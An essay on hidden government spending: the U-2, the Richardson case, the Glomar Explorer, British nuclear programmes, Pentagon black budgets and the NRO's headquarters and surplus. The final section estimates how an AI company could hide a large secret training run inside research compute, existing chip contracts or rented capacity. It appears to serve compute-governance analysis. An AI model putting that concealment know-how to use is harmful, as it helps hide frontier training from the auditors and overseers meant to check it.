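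The planes came in under budget, at $18,977,597 including Lockheed's profit, or less than $1 million each. But anyone who saw only the Lockheed contract would have missed much of the project's cost. The price excluded the engines and cameras, and the Air Force provided 109 of the 357 people in the project's April 1955 staffing plan, compared with 92 from the CIA.

The U-2's cost was therefore hidden in two budgets, the CIA's reserve and the Air Force's engine orders. The $35 million was small enough for this to work. It was less than 2 percent of what the Manhattan Project had cost, and the CIA did not have to ask Congress for a special vote. Four senior members of Congress learned of the plane in early 1956, including Taber and Cannon, who had toured Oak Ridge as Groves's guests eleven years earlier.

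Officials said the U-2 studied the weather, a plausible cover story for a plane that flew very high and carried no weapons. The story failed after a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 deep inside the Soviet Union on May 1, 1960. American officials announced that a weather plane had gone astray, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that he had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive.

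The crash revealed the plane and its purpose, but not how much it cost. When the CIA published part of its history in 1998, it blacked out much of it, and it did not release most of the figures until 2013, after Richelson requested a new review. Chris Pocock, a historian of the plane, noticed that even then the CIA withheld four lines of the passage on covert funding.

### A taxpayer asks for the accounts

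The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money "from time to time". In 1967 a taxpayer named Richardson wrote to the Government Printing Office to ask for the document that met this requirement. The Treasury sent him its regular statement of receipts and expenditures. He wrote back, quoted the CIA Act, and asked whether the act cast doubt on the statement's authenticity. He had reason to ask, because if other agencies' figures included money that had gone to the CIA, the total could be correct while several of the lines were wrong. The Treasury replied that it had no more information, and Richardson sued.

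Richardson asked the courts to strike down the certificate clause, or at least to stop the Treasury from presenting its statement as the account the Constitution requires. The trial judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court revived it. In June 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the case by five votes to four in *United States et al. v. Richardson*.

The majority held that Richardson lacked standing, the right to bring his case in federal court, so it did not decide whether the CIA's secret accounts were constitutional. A plaintiff has to show that a law has injured him in particular, or is about to. *Flast v. Cohen* (1968) had made a narrow exception for taxpayers who claim that Congress's use of its taxing and spending power violates a specific constitutional limit on that power. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Richardson did not qualify because he was challenging a rule about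 accounting, not a tax or an expenditure. Richardson also complained that he could not vote intelligently without knowing what the CIA spent, but he shared that complaint with every other citizen.

The appeals court had seen a problem with this reasoning, which was that a taxpayer may challenge unlawful spending but cannot challenge spending he has no way to discover. Burger conceded that if Richardson could not sue, perhaps nobody could. He took this as a sign that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and the voters, who can replace representatives they think have failed to supervise the CIA.

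In a footnote, Burger suggested how he might have answered the constitutional question. He thought Congress had full power to decide how detailed the accounts must be. He took the clause's history to suggest that the framers meant to allow some secrecy, though he admitted that the evidence was inconclusive. He gave more weight to the nearly two centuries in which Congress had exempted certain secret activities from full public reporting and the country had accepted this.

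Justice William Douglas drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. George Mason had proposed the requirement at the Constitutional Convention and later told Virginia's ratifying convention that, though diplomacy and military operations might need secrecy, the receipts and expenditures of public money never did. James Madison had suggested "from time to time" instead of a yearly account because, under the previous government, officials who could not meet a fixed deadline had stopped publishing accounts altogether. Douglas asked whether Congress could exempt every agency if it could exempt the CIA. Voters can already remove a congressman for any reason, so the clause adds nothing if only elections enforce it.

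Justice Potter Stewart, also dissenting, took no position on whether the government had to provide the accounts. He argued that a court should hear Richardson's claim for information just as it would hear a claim for an unpaid debt, even if the claim turned out to be wrong. The Freedom of Information Act already let anyone sue for government records without proving a special injury. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, thought the clause Richardson relied on might be "the most democratic of limitations" on spending, but feared that unelected judges would supervise the whole government if any citizen could sue over how it ran.

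Douglas was more persuasive about the clause, and the long practice Burger cited supports his view less than it seems to. A certificate under the 1793 law concealed what a payment was for but still stated the amount, and the money came from a fund that Congress had openly voted. The 1949 Act let the CIA conceal the amount as well, so most of those two centuries of practice offer little precedent for it. On standing, the majority followed the Court's earlier cases fairly closely. But its remedy, elections, was weak because voters would have to judge how well Congress watched a budget whose size neither they nor most members of Congress knew.

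The decision left the certificate clause in place, and the clause is still in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense). Congress has since added a duty to notify its intelligence committees of some unusual spending.

### Howard Hughes's mining ship

That same summer the CIA tried to raise a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in 1968. Project Azorian needed an enormous purpose-built ship that could stay over one spot for weeks while Soviet vessels watched. The CIA could not hide the ship, so it needed an innocent explanation for it. Howard Hughes, a reclusive billionaire, lent his name, and his company announced that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* would collect lumps of manganese from the seabed.

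Hughes owned all of the company, which made it unusually good cover. No outside shareholders could question its heavy spending on an unproven kind of mining, and the public expected strange ventures from him. The ship's cranes and the long pipe it lowered to the bottom also looked like mining equipment. With the U-2, the government had hidden its payments to an aircraft manufacturer. Here the company appeared to be spending its own money, so a search of the federal budget would not have revealed the project.

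The money in fact came from intelligence funds, which Congress approved mostly as part of the defense budget. President Nixon, a small committee of senior officials and apparently a few leading members of Congress knew about the mission, as did many of the contractors' staff. The crew got hold of the submarine, but much of it broke away during the lift.

The secret came out after a burglary that probably had nothing to do with espionage. In June 1974 burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles, and officials feared that the stolen papers included one describing the project. To look for it, they had to tell investigators why it mattered. Reporters learned of the story, and the *Los Angeles Times* printed a partly mistaken version early in 1975. William Colby, the CIA's director, persuaded several other news organizations to wait, as Rayburn had once persuaded a single reporter, but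 the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story in March.

Los Angeles County then tried to tax the ship. The county could tax it if it belonged to Hughes but not if it belonged to the federal government, so to avoid the tax, officials had to say that the government owned it, which they eventually did. The burglary was bad luck, but the tax bill was a foreseeable result of the cover, since private owners have to deal with tax assessors and government projects don't. The CIA continued to refuse to confirm or deny that it had records about its dealings with the press, and American lawyers still call that reply a "Glomar response".

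### British bombs in the ordinary votes

British governments could hide weapons spending without a law like the 1949 Act. Ministers propose how much to spend, and Parliament votes on the amounts but very rarely changes them. A minister whose government had a majority could put a secret project under a broad budget heading and say nothing about it if no one asked.

Clement Attlee's Labour government hid the cost of Britain's first atomic bomb in the budget of the Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for the armed forces and also ran atomic research. Attlee and a handful of ministers decided to build the bomb in January 1947, without consulting the full cabinet. The public knew about the atomic research, which also promised electricity, so a reactor that made plutonium for a bomb looked like part of that program. In May 1948 the defence minister told the House of Commons, in reply to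 an arranged question, that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but he declined to give details. From then on an attentive member of Parliament could know about the project and its purpose, but could not find its cost in the published estimates.

When Winston Churchill returned as prime minister in October 1951, he learned privately how much Labour had spent on the atomic bomb without Parliament noticing, and was astonished. He had been better placed than almost anyone to ask about the spending, having run the wartime government that began Britain's atomic work and then led the opposition for six years. He did not want to stop the bomb, however, and kept much the same secrecy until Britain tested it in 1952.

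Later governments did the same with Chevaline, an upgrade to the Polaris missiles on Britain's submarines that added decoys and tougher warheads to get past the defences around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government started the project, and the Labour governments of Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued it, although many in their party opposed new nuclear weapons. Only a few ministers followed the details. The money came from the ordinary defence budget, which already included Polaris, and officials did not list Chevaline separately. The project hardly needed a cover story, because maintaining an existing missile is routine and expensive.

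As with Attlee's bomb, a new government disclosed the secret. Early in Margaret Thatcher's first term, her defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons about Chevaline and its cost. The Conservatives were preparing to replace Polaris and had less reason than Labour to avoid the subject. By then Britain had spent most of the money, and the cost had risen far above the first estimates. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending after the event, later criticized the Ministry of Defence for leaving Parliament uninformed for so long. The committee could examine how the ministry had managed the project, but it was years too late to challenge the decision to build it.

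## 1980–2026: Special access programs, hidden reserves and published totals

British ministers could leave Chevaline out of the published estimates, but Congress expected the Pentagon to list each weapons program and its cost. During the military buildup of the 1980s, the Pentagon kept many secret programs on the list but gave them code names, left their costs blank, or both.

### Code names and blank lines

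Tim Weiner, a reporter for the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, told C-SPAN that he started looking into the Pentagon's secret spending in April 1986. He found "hundreds of programs camouflaged under code names, their costs deleted", as quoted in Larson's review of Weiner's book *Blank Check*. His newspaper series won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988. The *National Journal* complained that he had based it on the magazine's own 1986 story, but the prize's executive committee found no cause to question the award, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Complaint Over Prize Is Rejected by Pulitzer Panel*.

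Larson gives Weiner's figure for the black budget as $36 billion, nearly a quarter of the Pentagon's budget. That share is too high. The Pentagon was spending roughly $300 billion a year, so $36 billion was about an eighth. The quarter probably refers to weapons and research alone. In *The dark secret of black budget*, Weiner estimated that more than two-thirds of the money was in the accounts for research, development and procurement. That would be at least $24 billion, or a fifth of the roughly $120 billion in those accounts. He thought at least half of the black budget paid for the CIA, spy satellites and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

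If a budget omits the costs of some programs but prints a total, readers can subtract to find the combined cost of the omitted programs. Suppose a budget lists twelve aircraft programs with a total of $10 billion, and the ten programs with printed costs add up to $7 billion. The other two must cost $3 billion together. Outside analysts estimated secret spending partly by this kind of subtraction. They could find the amount fairly easily, but not what the money bought.

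Lockheed's F-117, an attack plane that radar could hardly detect, first flew in 1981. The Air Force did not admit it existed until November 1988, five years after the first unit was ready for combat. Its pilots flew at night from a remote base in Nevada, where they also kept ordinary A-7 attack jets as cover.

The Air Force admitted early on that it was developing the B-2 bomber, and mainly hid the cost. The full price, about $70 billion for 132 planes, came out in 1989, when the Air Force had already spent more than $20 billion. Many members of Congress balked, the Cold War was ending, and the government eventually bought only 21. Secrecy had prevented a public argument about the bomber's price for most of the decade, much as Vannevar Bush had hoped to avoid a hearing on the atomic bomb in 1942.

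A code name could also attract attention. A budget document from early 1985 listed "Aurora" at about $80 million for one year and about $2.3 billion for the next. A jump that large suggests an aircraft about to go into production, and enthusiasts spent years looking for a secret spy plane. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later wrote that Aurora was only a name for the B-2 competition's funding. The name hid the purpose well, but the Pentagon would have attracted less attention by adding the money to the budget line for an ordinary existing aircraft.

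### Who hears about a special access program

Both aircraft were special access programs, which are classified programs with tighter access rules than their secrecy level alone requires. An officer with a top-secret clearance could not read about the F-117 unless he was on the program's access list. Members of Congress also had trouble getting information, and in December 1987 they passed a law that requires regular reports on such programs.

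The law, now section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees by March 1 each year. The report must give the total amount requested for all such programs and, for each one, a brief description, its major milestones and its actual cost in every past year. From these figures, a committee can see when a program falls behind schedule or doubles in cost. With such figures, Bush's committee would have quickly noticed the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge.

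The Secretary can leave a program out of the report if he decides that including it would harm national security. Officials call this a waived program. He must then give the information to the chairman and the senior minority member of each of the four defense committees, two for military policy and two for appropriations, so eight members hear about the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy & Government Bulletin* also gives the number as eight.

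The law now requires the Secretary of Defense to disclose waived programs to the members of Congress who run the committees that examine the defense budget. The other members of those committees still vote on a total that includes the programs. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders told almost the same number of members, seven, about the atomic bomb. But Roosevelt could have told nobody, and he chose party leaders who could control the vote.

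Officials could get around a reporting law by calling a restricted program something else. Congress has since required a yearly report on programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", another way of restricting access. According to PolicyRisk, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence may no longer take away the defense committees' access to classified programs if the committees already had it when a 2022 defense act became law. Under a similar rule, some agencies outside the Defense Department must notify congressional leaders, wait 30 days before starting a program, and brief the leaders before spending money on it.

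These rules depend on officials knowing what their programs cost and on members of Congress reading what officials send them, but neither happened at the satellite agency.

### An office building near Dulles Airport

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and runs American spy satellites. Its existence was secret until September 1992. For most of its history it consisted of three rival branches under the Air Force, the CIA and the Navy. Around 1990, senators pressed the NRO to house them in one place to save money.

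The NRO used Rockwell International, a defense contractor, to hide its new headquarters. A Rockwell subsidiary bought 68 acres in Chantilly, Virginia, in November 1990. *Westfields—Separating Facts from Flamboyant Headlines* (Moreno, 2015) describes how NRO staff directed the search for property while real estate agents and the subsidiary dealt with the sellers. The site contractor planted between 1,500 and 2,000 trees around the edge, which helped screen the buildings, and Fairfax County gave the project an environmental award.

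Even the price of the land is uncertain. *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program*, the National Reconnaissance Office's own history, gives it as $4 million. The project's manager, Roger Marsh, remembered paying about $8.25 a square foot, or roughly $24 million, though part of that was for roads and sewers.

The NRO also never asked Congress for the cost of the whole building. An intelligence agency's request had a base, which carried existing activities forward from the year before, and new initiatives, which the agency had to explain. The NRO put the construction money in the base. Suppose an agency's base is $500 million one year, including $50 million for foundations. The next year it again asks for $500 million, now including $50 million for walls. A member of Congress who looks for increases finds none. The building cost about $310 million, which would have averaged about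 $50 million a year over the six budgets from 1990 to 1995. The NRO could find that much in its large budget without asking for an obvious increase.

The Senate Intelligence Committee learned the price from an audit in 1994. According to a magazine article that Moreno cites, a committee staff member saw the construction site on his way to Dulles Airport in January. He knew from a briefing that there would be four buildings, but the size astonished him. The committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, gave a different account, which may also be true. He said the audit grew out of a survey of all intelligence buildings that he and the vice chairman, John Warner, had ordered in 1993.

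The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), the record of a hearing on August 10, 1994, shows how hard it was to work out the project's cost. In November 1992 the NRO told the committee's staff that the project would cost $175 a square foot, not counting taxes, utilities, furniture and office supplies, but did not give a total. The staff multiplied this by 1.06 million square feet and got $186 million. In the spring of 1994, the auditors received a chart with a total of $347 million, or about $327 a square foot. On August 8, President Clinton declassified the building, and the stated price became $310 million. DeConcini said he looked forward to hearing how the agency had saved $37 million in a few days.

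### Did the agency deceive Congress?

Several senators thought so. In its 1991 intelligence bill, Congress had required the NRO to get the committees' approval before buying land or buildings. In the 1994 bill it demanded complete details of every program's whole request, including the base. Warner said the NRO had nevertheless "buried" the building in the base again for 1995. DeConcini's staff checked every hearing at which Martin Faga, the NRO's director from 1989 to 1993, had appeared before the committee's members, and found that he had never mentioned the building.

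The NRO had a fairly good answer. Faga had worked for the House Intelligence Committee and expected trouble, because people who could not judge the price of a satellite would "all think they understand real estate". Investigators found 22 letters he had written to the committees about the project. In October 1992 the NRO asked to shift money to build a fourth tower, and Congress moved $22 million two months later. Warner reviewed the budgets from 1990 onward and told the hearing that the committee had known about the building, though not its full size or cost. DeConcini conceded that the committee "should have asked more questions".

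The House Intelligence Committee had received the same kind of information and sided with the NRO. Larry Combest, then a member of the minority, blamed the senators for neglecting their committee work. A joint review by the CIA and the Defense Department, published that November, found no intent to mislead Congress and concluded that the construction cost was reasonable. But it found that the NRO had ignored a budget guideline that called for treating the building as a new initiative, and that the headquarters had room for at least 500 more people. The CIA and the Defense Department ran the NRO, so they were not neutral judges of its intentions, but the House committee had independently reached a similar view.

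The simplest explanation is that the committees received accurate information in pieces and nobody, including the NRO, added it up. Senator Howard Metzenbaum said the agency had struggled to give the auditors a total because it had never budgeted separately for the building. "They had never even told themselves how much they were spending," he said. Groves also put money under a broad budget heading, but the Army could tell Engel and his colleagues what it had spent on the bomb when they asked.

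As with the Hughes ship, private ownership led to tax bills, and Rockwell had to pay real estate tax on a government headquarters. The review recommended recovering the money. The Senate withheld $50 million until the review was finished and capped the building's cost at $310 million. Congress also required intelligence agencies to list any construction project above $750,000 separately in the budget, so they could no longer hide a new office building in the base.

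### Billions left over

Questions about the building led Senate investigators to the NRO's other accounts, which held far more money than the headquarters had cost. That September, the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995) reported that the agency had more than $1 billion in unspent funds and had not told Congress or its superiors at the CIA and the Pentagon. Congressional staff believed that some of this money had helped pay for the headquarters.

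The first estimate was $1.7 billion, from a survey in July 1995, according to the agency's history. By January 1996, the *New York Times* was reporting more than $2 billion. In May, a new financial manager brought in to sort out the accounts put it at about $4 billion. The agency's history gives the final figure as $3.7 billion.

The surplus had several causes. Congress paid in advance for satellites that took years to build, and when a contractor fell behind schedule, the money stayed in the program's account. Officials also canceled some programs after Congress had funded them, overestimated the cost of others, and set money aside for problems that never happened. In a House debate reprinted in the Congressional Record in May 1996, Combest added that some of the money was for replacing satellites, but the old ones had worked so well that the NRO did not yet need new ones.

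The surplus was also split among between 7 and 12 programs, according to Norman Dicks, a Democrat on the House committee. If they shared the $3.7 billion equally, each held about $310 million to $530 million, or roughly $60 million to $105 million for each year from 1991 to 1995. The agency's satellite programs often cost more than a billion dollars, so a program manager could easily see a reserve of that size as sensible caution.

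The NRO compartmentalized its accounts as it did its satellites, which hid the total of these reserves from its own leaders as well as from outsiders. For decades each program office kept its own secret books and did not regularly tell the NRO's comptroller how much money it had carried forward. The agency reorganized its branches in 1992 but did not combine their accounting. According to the NRO's history, neither its top leaders nor the heads of the other program offices knew the total.

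This hid the money from the overseers and, to a large extent, from the leaders too, but nobody had to plan it. An engineer who wanted to hide a private project from the NRO's director in 1994 would have found hundreds of millions of dollars in accounts the director did not see. There is no evidence that anyone used the money this way.

### Prudence or cleverness?

The agency's defenders said the reserves were a normal part of managing satellites. They argued that the money let programs keep running if Congress failed to pass a budget on time, and that managers had no reason to rush to spend what was left at the end of each year. Dicks called the money a "management reserve" and blamed the trouble on "lousy bookkeeping", saying the NRO would eventually have spent all of it legally on the programs for which Congress had voted it. Senator Robert Kerrey, the Senate committee's vice chairman,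 found that the agency had not lost or misspent any money.

Barney Frank, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, said, "I think this was cleverness on their part." The money did not go back to reduce the deficit, so intelligence and defense officials could spend it on other things. An agency that expects this has good reason to request more than it needs. Frank pointed out that the committees had already limited the NRO to one month of carried-forward money, and that the reported surplus had then doubled. Dicks answered that the reported total rose because the new financial manager had gone back through old accounts.

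Bernie Sanders, then a congressman from Vermont, recalled that leaders of both parties had told the House a year earlier that intelligence needed every nickel. In fact, Congress had been voting new money for the NRO when it already had billions it did not need that year. The leaders may have been sincere, since the NRO's own directors did not know the total.

Frank was right about the incentive, but his charge of cleverness is harder to prove. If the agency's leaders did not know about the reserve, they could not have planned its size. Individual managers might still have padded their own programs, each knowing only about his own few hundred million dollars. Congress took back $1.2 billion to make up for earlier years and moved another $820 million to peacekeeping in Bosnia.

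On February 26, 1996, Defense Secretary William Perry and CIA director John Deutch removed the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill. They said the office had to improve its management and regain its credibility. Lewthwaite's *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office* reported that nobody alleged fraud and that both men were to get other jobs in intelligence. Harris had become director only in 1994, after much of the surplus had probably built up. Hill had been deputy director since 1982, so he had more opportunity to ask what the program offices were holding.

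The removals and a new central accounting system worked fairly well. The inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department also examined the NRO and made at least 37 recommendations. By 2013 the NRO had received a clean audit opinion four years in a row. The Federation of American Scientists' *Redacted Budget Book Provides a Peek at the NRO* (2013) described this as unprecedented among intelligence agencies. Secret spending can evidently pass an audit if auditors have access and the agency keeps its accounts in one system.

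Congress's enthusiasm for openness did not last as long. In 1994 Kerrey had praised the decision to declassify the NRO's headquarters. By 2000 he was saying "We've got to get back to black," and a commission he co-chaired recommended a new, completely secret office inside the NRO, exempt from many of the government's funding rules.

### What a published total shows

During the 1996 debate, Frank complained that the law forbade him to tell the public the size of the intelligence budget. He could not even give the NRO's surplus as a percentage of it, because anyone could then have worked out the total. But Sanders had just told the House that his amendment would cut the budget by 10 percent, or approximately $3 billion, which implied a total of about $30 billion.

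Congress made the total public in 2007, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. Within 30 days after the fiscal year ends, the Director of National Intelligence must publish how much Congress appropriated, according to *IC Budget* from the director's office (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. This figure covers only the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, NSA, NRO and other agencies that serve the whole government. The Defense Department voluntarily publishes a separate total for the Military Intelligence Program, which mainly supports the armed forces.

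The national program received $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). That was $3.2 billion less than the year before. The government requested $81.9 billion for fiscal 2026 and, in April 2026, the same amount for fiscal 2027. The military program received $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reported in October 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the department's request as $33.6 billion, $2.7 billion more than Congress provided.

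These figures show how much the government spends on intelligence and whether the amount is rising, but not what Congress refused to pay for in 2026 or whether anything changed between the two requests for $81.9 billion. The agencies could cancel a $2 billion satellite, start a different kind of $2 billion program, and ask for the same total. A new project costing $500 million a year would be 0.6 percent of the request, almost exactly the atomic bomb's share of the cost of the Second World War.

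Officials can also change the published intelligence total without changing what they do. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*, a report from around the time of the 2007 law, noted that the Defense Department moved battlefield intelligence programs into and out of the intelligence budget. If the department decided that a $1 billion fleet of drones belonged to an ordinary Army account, published intelligence spending would fall by $1 billion even though the fleet kept flying. Secret weapons that are not intelligence programs, such as the B-2 when it was secret, do not appear in either published intelligence total. Their funding is part of the larger defense budget, for which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides nearly $1.1 trillion, including intelligence.

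The public has seen a detailed breakdown of the national program once. In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of a secret budget summary obtained from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The summary covered the fiscal 2013 request of $52.6 billion, including about $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the NRO. The leak confirmed the total, which the government had already published. Many people were surprised that the CIA's share was larger than the NSA's.

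The leaked documents also show that the size of an agency's staff may be a poor guide to its budget. The NRO had a budget of $10.4 billion in fiscal 2012 and employed around 975 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is more than $10 million per employee. The 1949 Act lets the CIA hide its staff numbers, but an outsider who estimated the NRO's budget from salaries would have missed nearly all of it, because most of the money went to contractors who built and launched satellites.

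### Permission to alter the accounts

Besides appropriation totals, the public can see federal agencies' yearly financial statements, which show what the agencies spent, own and owe. In October 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which sets the rules for these statements, adopted Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56 (SFFAS 56), which allows agencies to alter their published statements to protect classified information.

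The simplest alteration moves an amount from one line to another without changing the total. If the Air Force spent $300 million on a secret aircraft, it could report the money under maintenance, and its total costs would still be correct. The standard also lets the government move a whole unit from one department's statement to another's, which makes both departments' totals wrong. The board can also issue interpretations that permit other changes, including ones that affect the totals, and some of these interpretations may be classified.

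The board allowed this because an agency with a secret program otherwise had to choose between a truthful line that might expose the program and a misleading one that might keep it from getting a clean audit. Auditors have to report when a statement departs from accounting standards. The problem became more urgent in 2018, when the Defense Department went through its first full audit. The board wanted agencies to protect secrets and still publish statements that were useful to most readers. Auditors with security clearances can still examine the real figures.

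Critics thought the board had given up too much. A Rolling Stone article argued that if agencies can modify their accounts, the true intelligence share of national spending is probably known to "God only". This goes somewhat too far, because Congress votes the intelligence total under the budget process and the Director must publish it under the 2007 law. An accounting standard for financial statements does not change either requirement, nor does it let an agency spend money Congress has not voted or withhold accounts from a committee entitled to see them.

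The criticism is stronger for ordinary departments. Readers could once assume that a department's audited statement was meant to be accurate, even if vague. Under SFFAS 56, agencies include a standard note explaining that accounting rules allow changes to protect classified information. An agency that has changed nothing prints the same note as one that has moved $300 million, because a note that appeared only in altered statements would reveal which ones had been altered. The note only partly answers the question Richardson put to the Treasury in 1967, since readers learn that the figures may have been changed but not whether they were.

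## 2023–2026: Could an AI company hide a large training project in its spending?

In 2023 an AI company would have struggled to hide a large training run because its whole budget was small. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure that year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion. A run could still be too large a share of the budget to hide, depending on its cost.

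### The price of one run

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. Each of its chips can do 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so they average 40 percent of that speed. An hour on one chip costs $2. The sum is then:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

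With 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days.

The imaginary run would be a small expense for a leading developer such as Anthropic. From July to September 2026, the company had revenue of $17 billion, operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to figures from its stock prospectus reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The run would have been 0.8 percent of that quarter's operating expenses, close to the atomic bomb's 0.6 percent share of the cost of the war. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in charges that quarter for a program that matches its employees' charitable donations, about fourteen times the cost of the run.

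The cost depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3 and that chips reach only 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pretraining. The same run would then cost between $119 million and $556 million. They assume even lower speeds for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage writing answers. If half of the operations went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent of top speed, and the rest ran at 40 percent, the run would cost about $347 million. All of these estimates are below 3.5 percent of Anthropic's costs for the quarter.

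A run of 10^26 operations would be larger than most of the runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less", and the company counted reinforcement learning in the figure. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Fable, may have used more. A company that wanted to match its own best model in secret might therefore need to spend more than $139 million.

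Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimated how much compute the company's models took, 机器之心 reported. Outsiders knew roughly how much Anthropic spent and could use the finished models, but they still could not work out the size of a training run. They would have even less information about a model that the company never released.

A run of this size would still be impossible to miss at a small company. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on all its research compute in the year to September 2025, almost exactly the price of the imaginary run. Its rival Z.ai spent $216 million over a similar period. For either company, the run would have replaced most or all of its other research.

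### Experiments, failures and larger projects

The $139 million covers one successful run by people who already know what to do. Developers first try out ideas on smaller models, generate data, and train models that they never release. In work published with the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models took less than a quarter of spending on research compute at each of three companies: 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The estimates are rough, and three companies is a small sample.

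If a hidden project needed preparation in the same proportions, its compute would cost about $1.45 billion at OpenAI's ratio, $1.13 billion at Z.ai's and $615 million at MiniMax's. It would also need staff and data. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. That left $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else, or about 70 cents for each dollar of research compute. At that rate, the most expensive version of the project would cost about $2.5 billion in total, which is 14 percent of Anthropic's costs for one quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because it includes sales costs that a secret project would not have.

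The table shows compute costs for projects of three sizes, using OpenAI's ratio for the experiments. A year's costs here means $70 billion, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter operating expenses.

| Operations in the final run | Cost of the final run | Share of one quarter's costs | Cost with experiments | Share of a year's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $139 million | 0.8% | $1.45 billion | 2% |
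| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 8% | $14.5 billion | 21% |
| 10^28 | $13.9 billion | 79% | $145 billion | 207% |

A company with Anthropic's finances could probably hide the smallest project in its budget totals. The middle project would take about a fifth of a year's costs. That is close to the share of "Engineer Service, Army" that the bomb would have needed in 1944, when the War Department had to explain its large requests to a subcommittee. The largest project would cost twice as much as everything else the company did.

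These limits rise as companies grow. Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year. If that continued, its spending would reach about $160 billion a year by late 2027, and the final run of 10^28 operations would cost 9 percent of that.

People inside the company could also do the work for much less than the table suggests. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. A secret group inside a leading company could do this more easily than any competitor, because it could use the company's own code, data and test results. If it had to repeat only a tenth of the experiments, the 10^26-operation project would need about $270 million of compute. That would be enough for a model much like the company's others, perhaps with different training data. A group that wanted to invent a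 new kind of model would have to pay for its own research, which is getting more expensive. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 improvements in pretraining and found that the compute needed to develop the demanding ones doubled each year.

The company's ordinary experiments would also be a good place to hide the run. Of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, about $4.5 billion went to something other than the final runs of released models. The imaginary run would be 3 percent of that host budget. The cover could be simple, since developers routinely train large models that they never release. Epoch AI describes one common kind, the "derisking run", in which a company tests its methods before committing to a final run. Someone who saw 100,000 chips training an unnamed model could easily mistake it for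 a derisking run.

The budget in which a company could hide a large training project can grow even while its final training runs shrink. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop it, because the company's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An outsider who followed only the published models would have thought that OpenAI was training less.

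### Chips that can do any job

The Army had to build Oak Ridge, in plain view of its neighbors, because no existing factory could separate enough uranium. An AI company can use the same chips to train a secret model one month and answer customers' questions the next. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns its jobs to four kinds of chips, supplied through several cloud companies. With this kind of system, a hidden run could begin as one more job in the queue, and when it finished, the chips would go back to other work, leaving no unused facility to explain.

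The run might not add anything to the company's bills either. Anthropic buys much of its compute under multi-year contracts, and a company with such a contract generally owes the money however it uses the chips. The $139 million is then the value of the chip time, and the finance staff would pay the same invoices with or without the run. Groves didn't have this advantage, because every ton of pipe for Oak Ridge was an extra purchase that some account had to cover. An AI company using chips it already has would mainly need to hide what the chips are doing, rather than what it spends.

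Leaders could instead rent chips elsewhere, perhaps through a subsidiary, much as the National Reconnaissance Office bought land through Rockwell. They would have a choice of suppliers. At the end of 2025, the leading developers together were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceX, which trains its own models, now rents chips to Anthropic and Google. But renting would add a new expense, which the company would have to record under some category.

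An additional computing bill might not stand out in an AI company's spending. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors discusses in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Microsoft had added $139 million to OpenAI's bill, the total would have risen by less than 1 percent. Almost any computing job could be included in such a large payment to one supplier, much as many kinds of spending could be included under a broad appropriation title.

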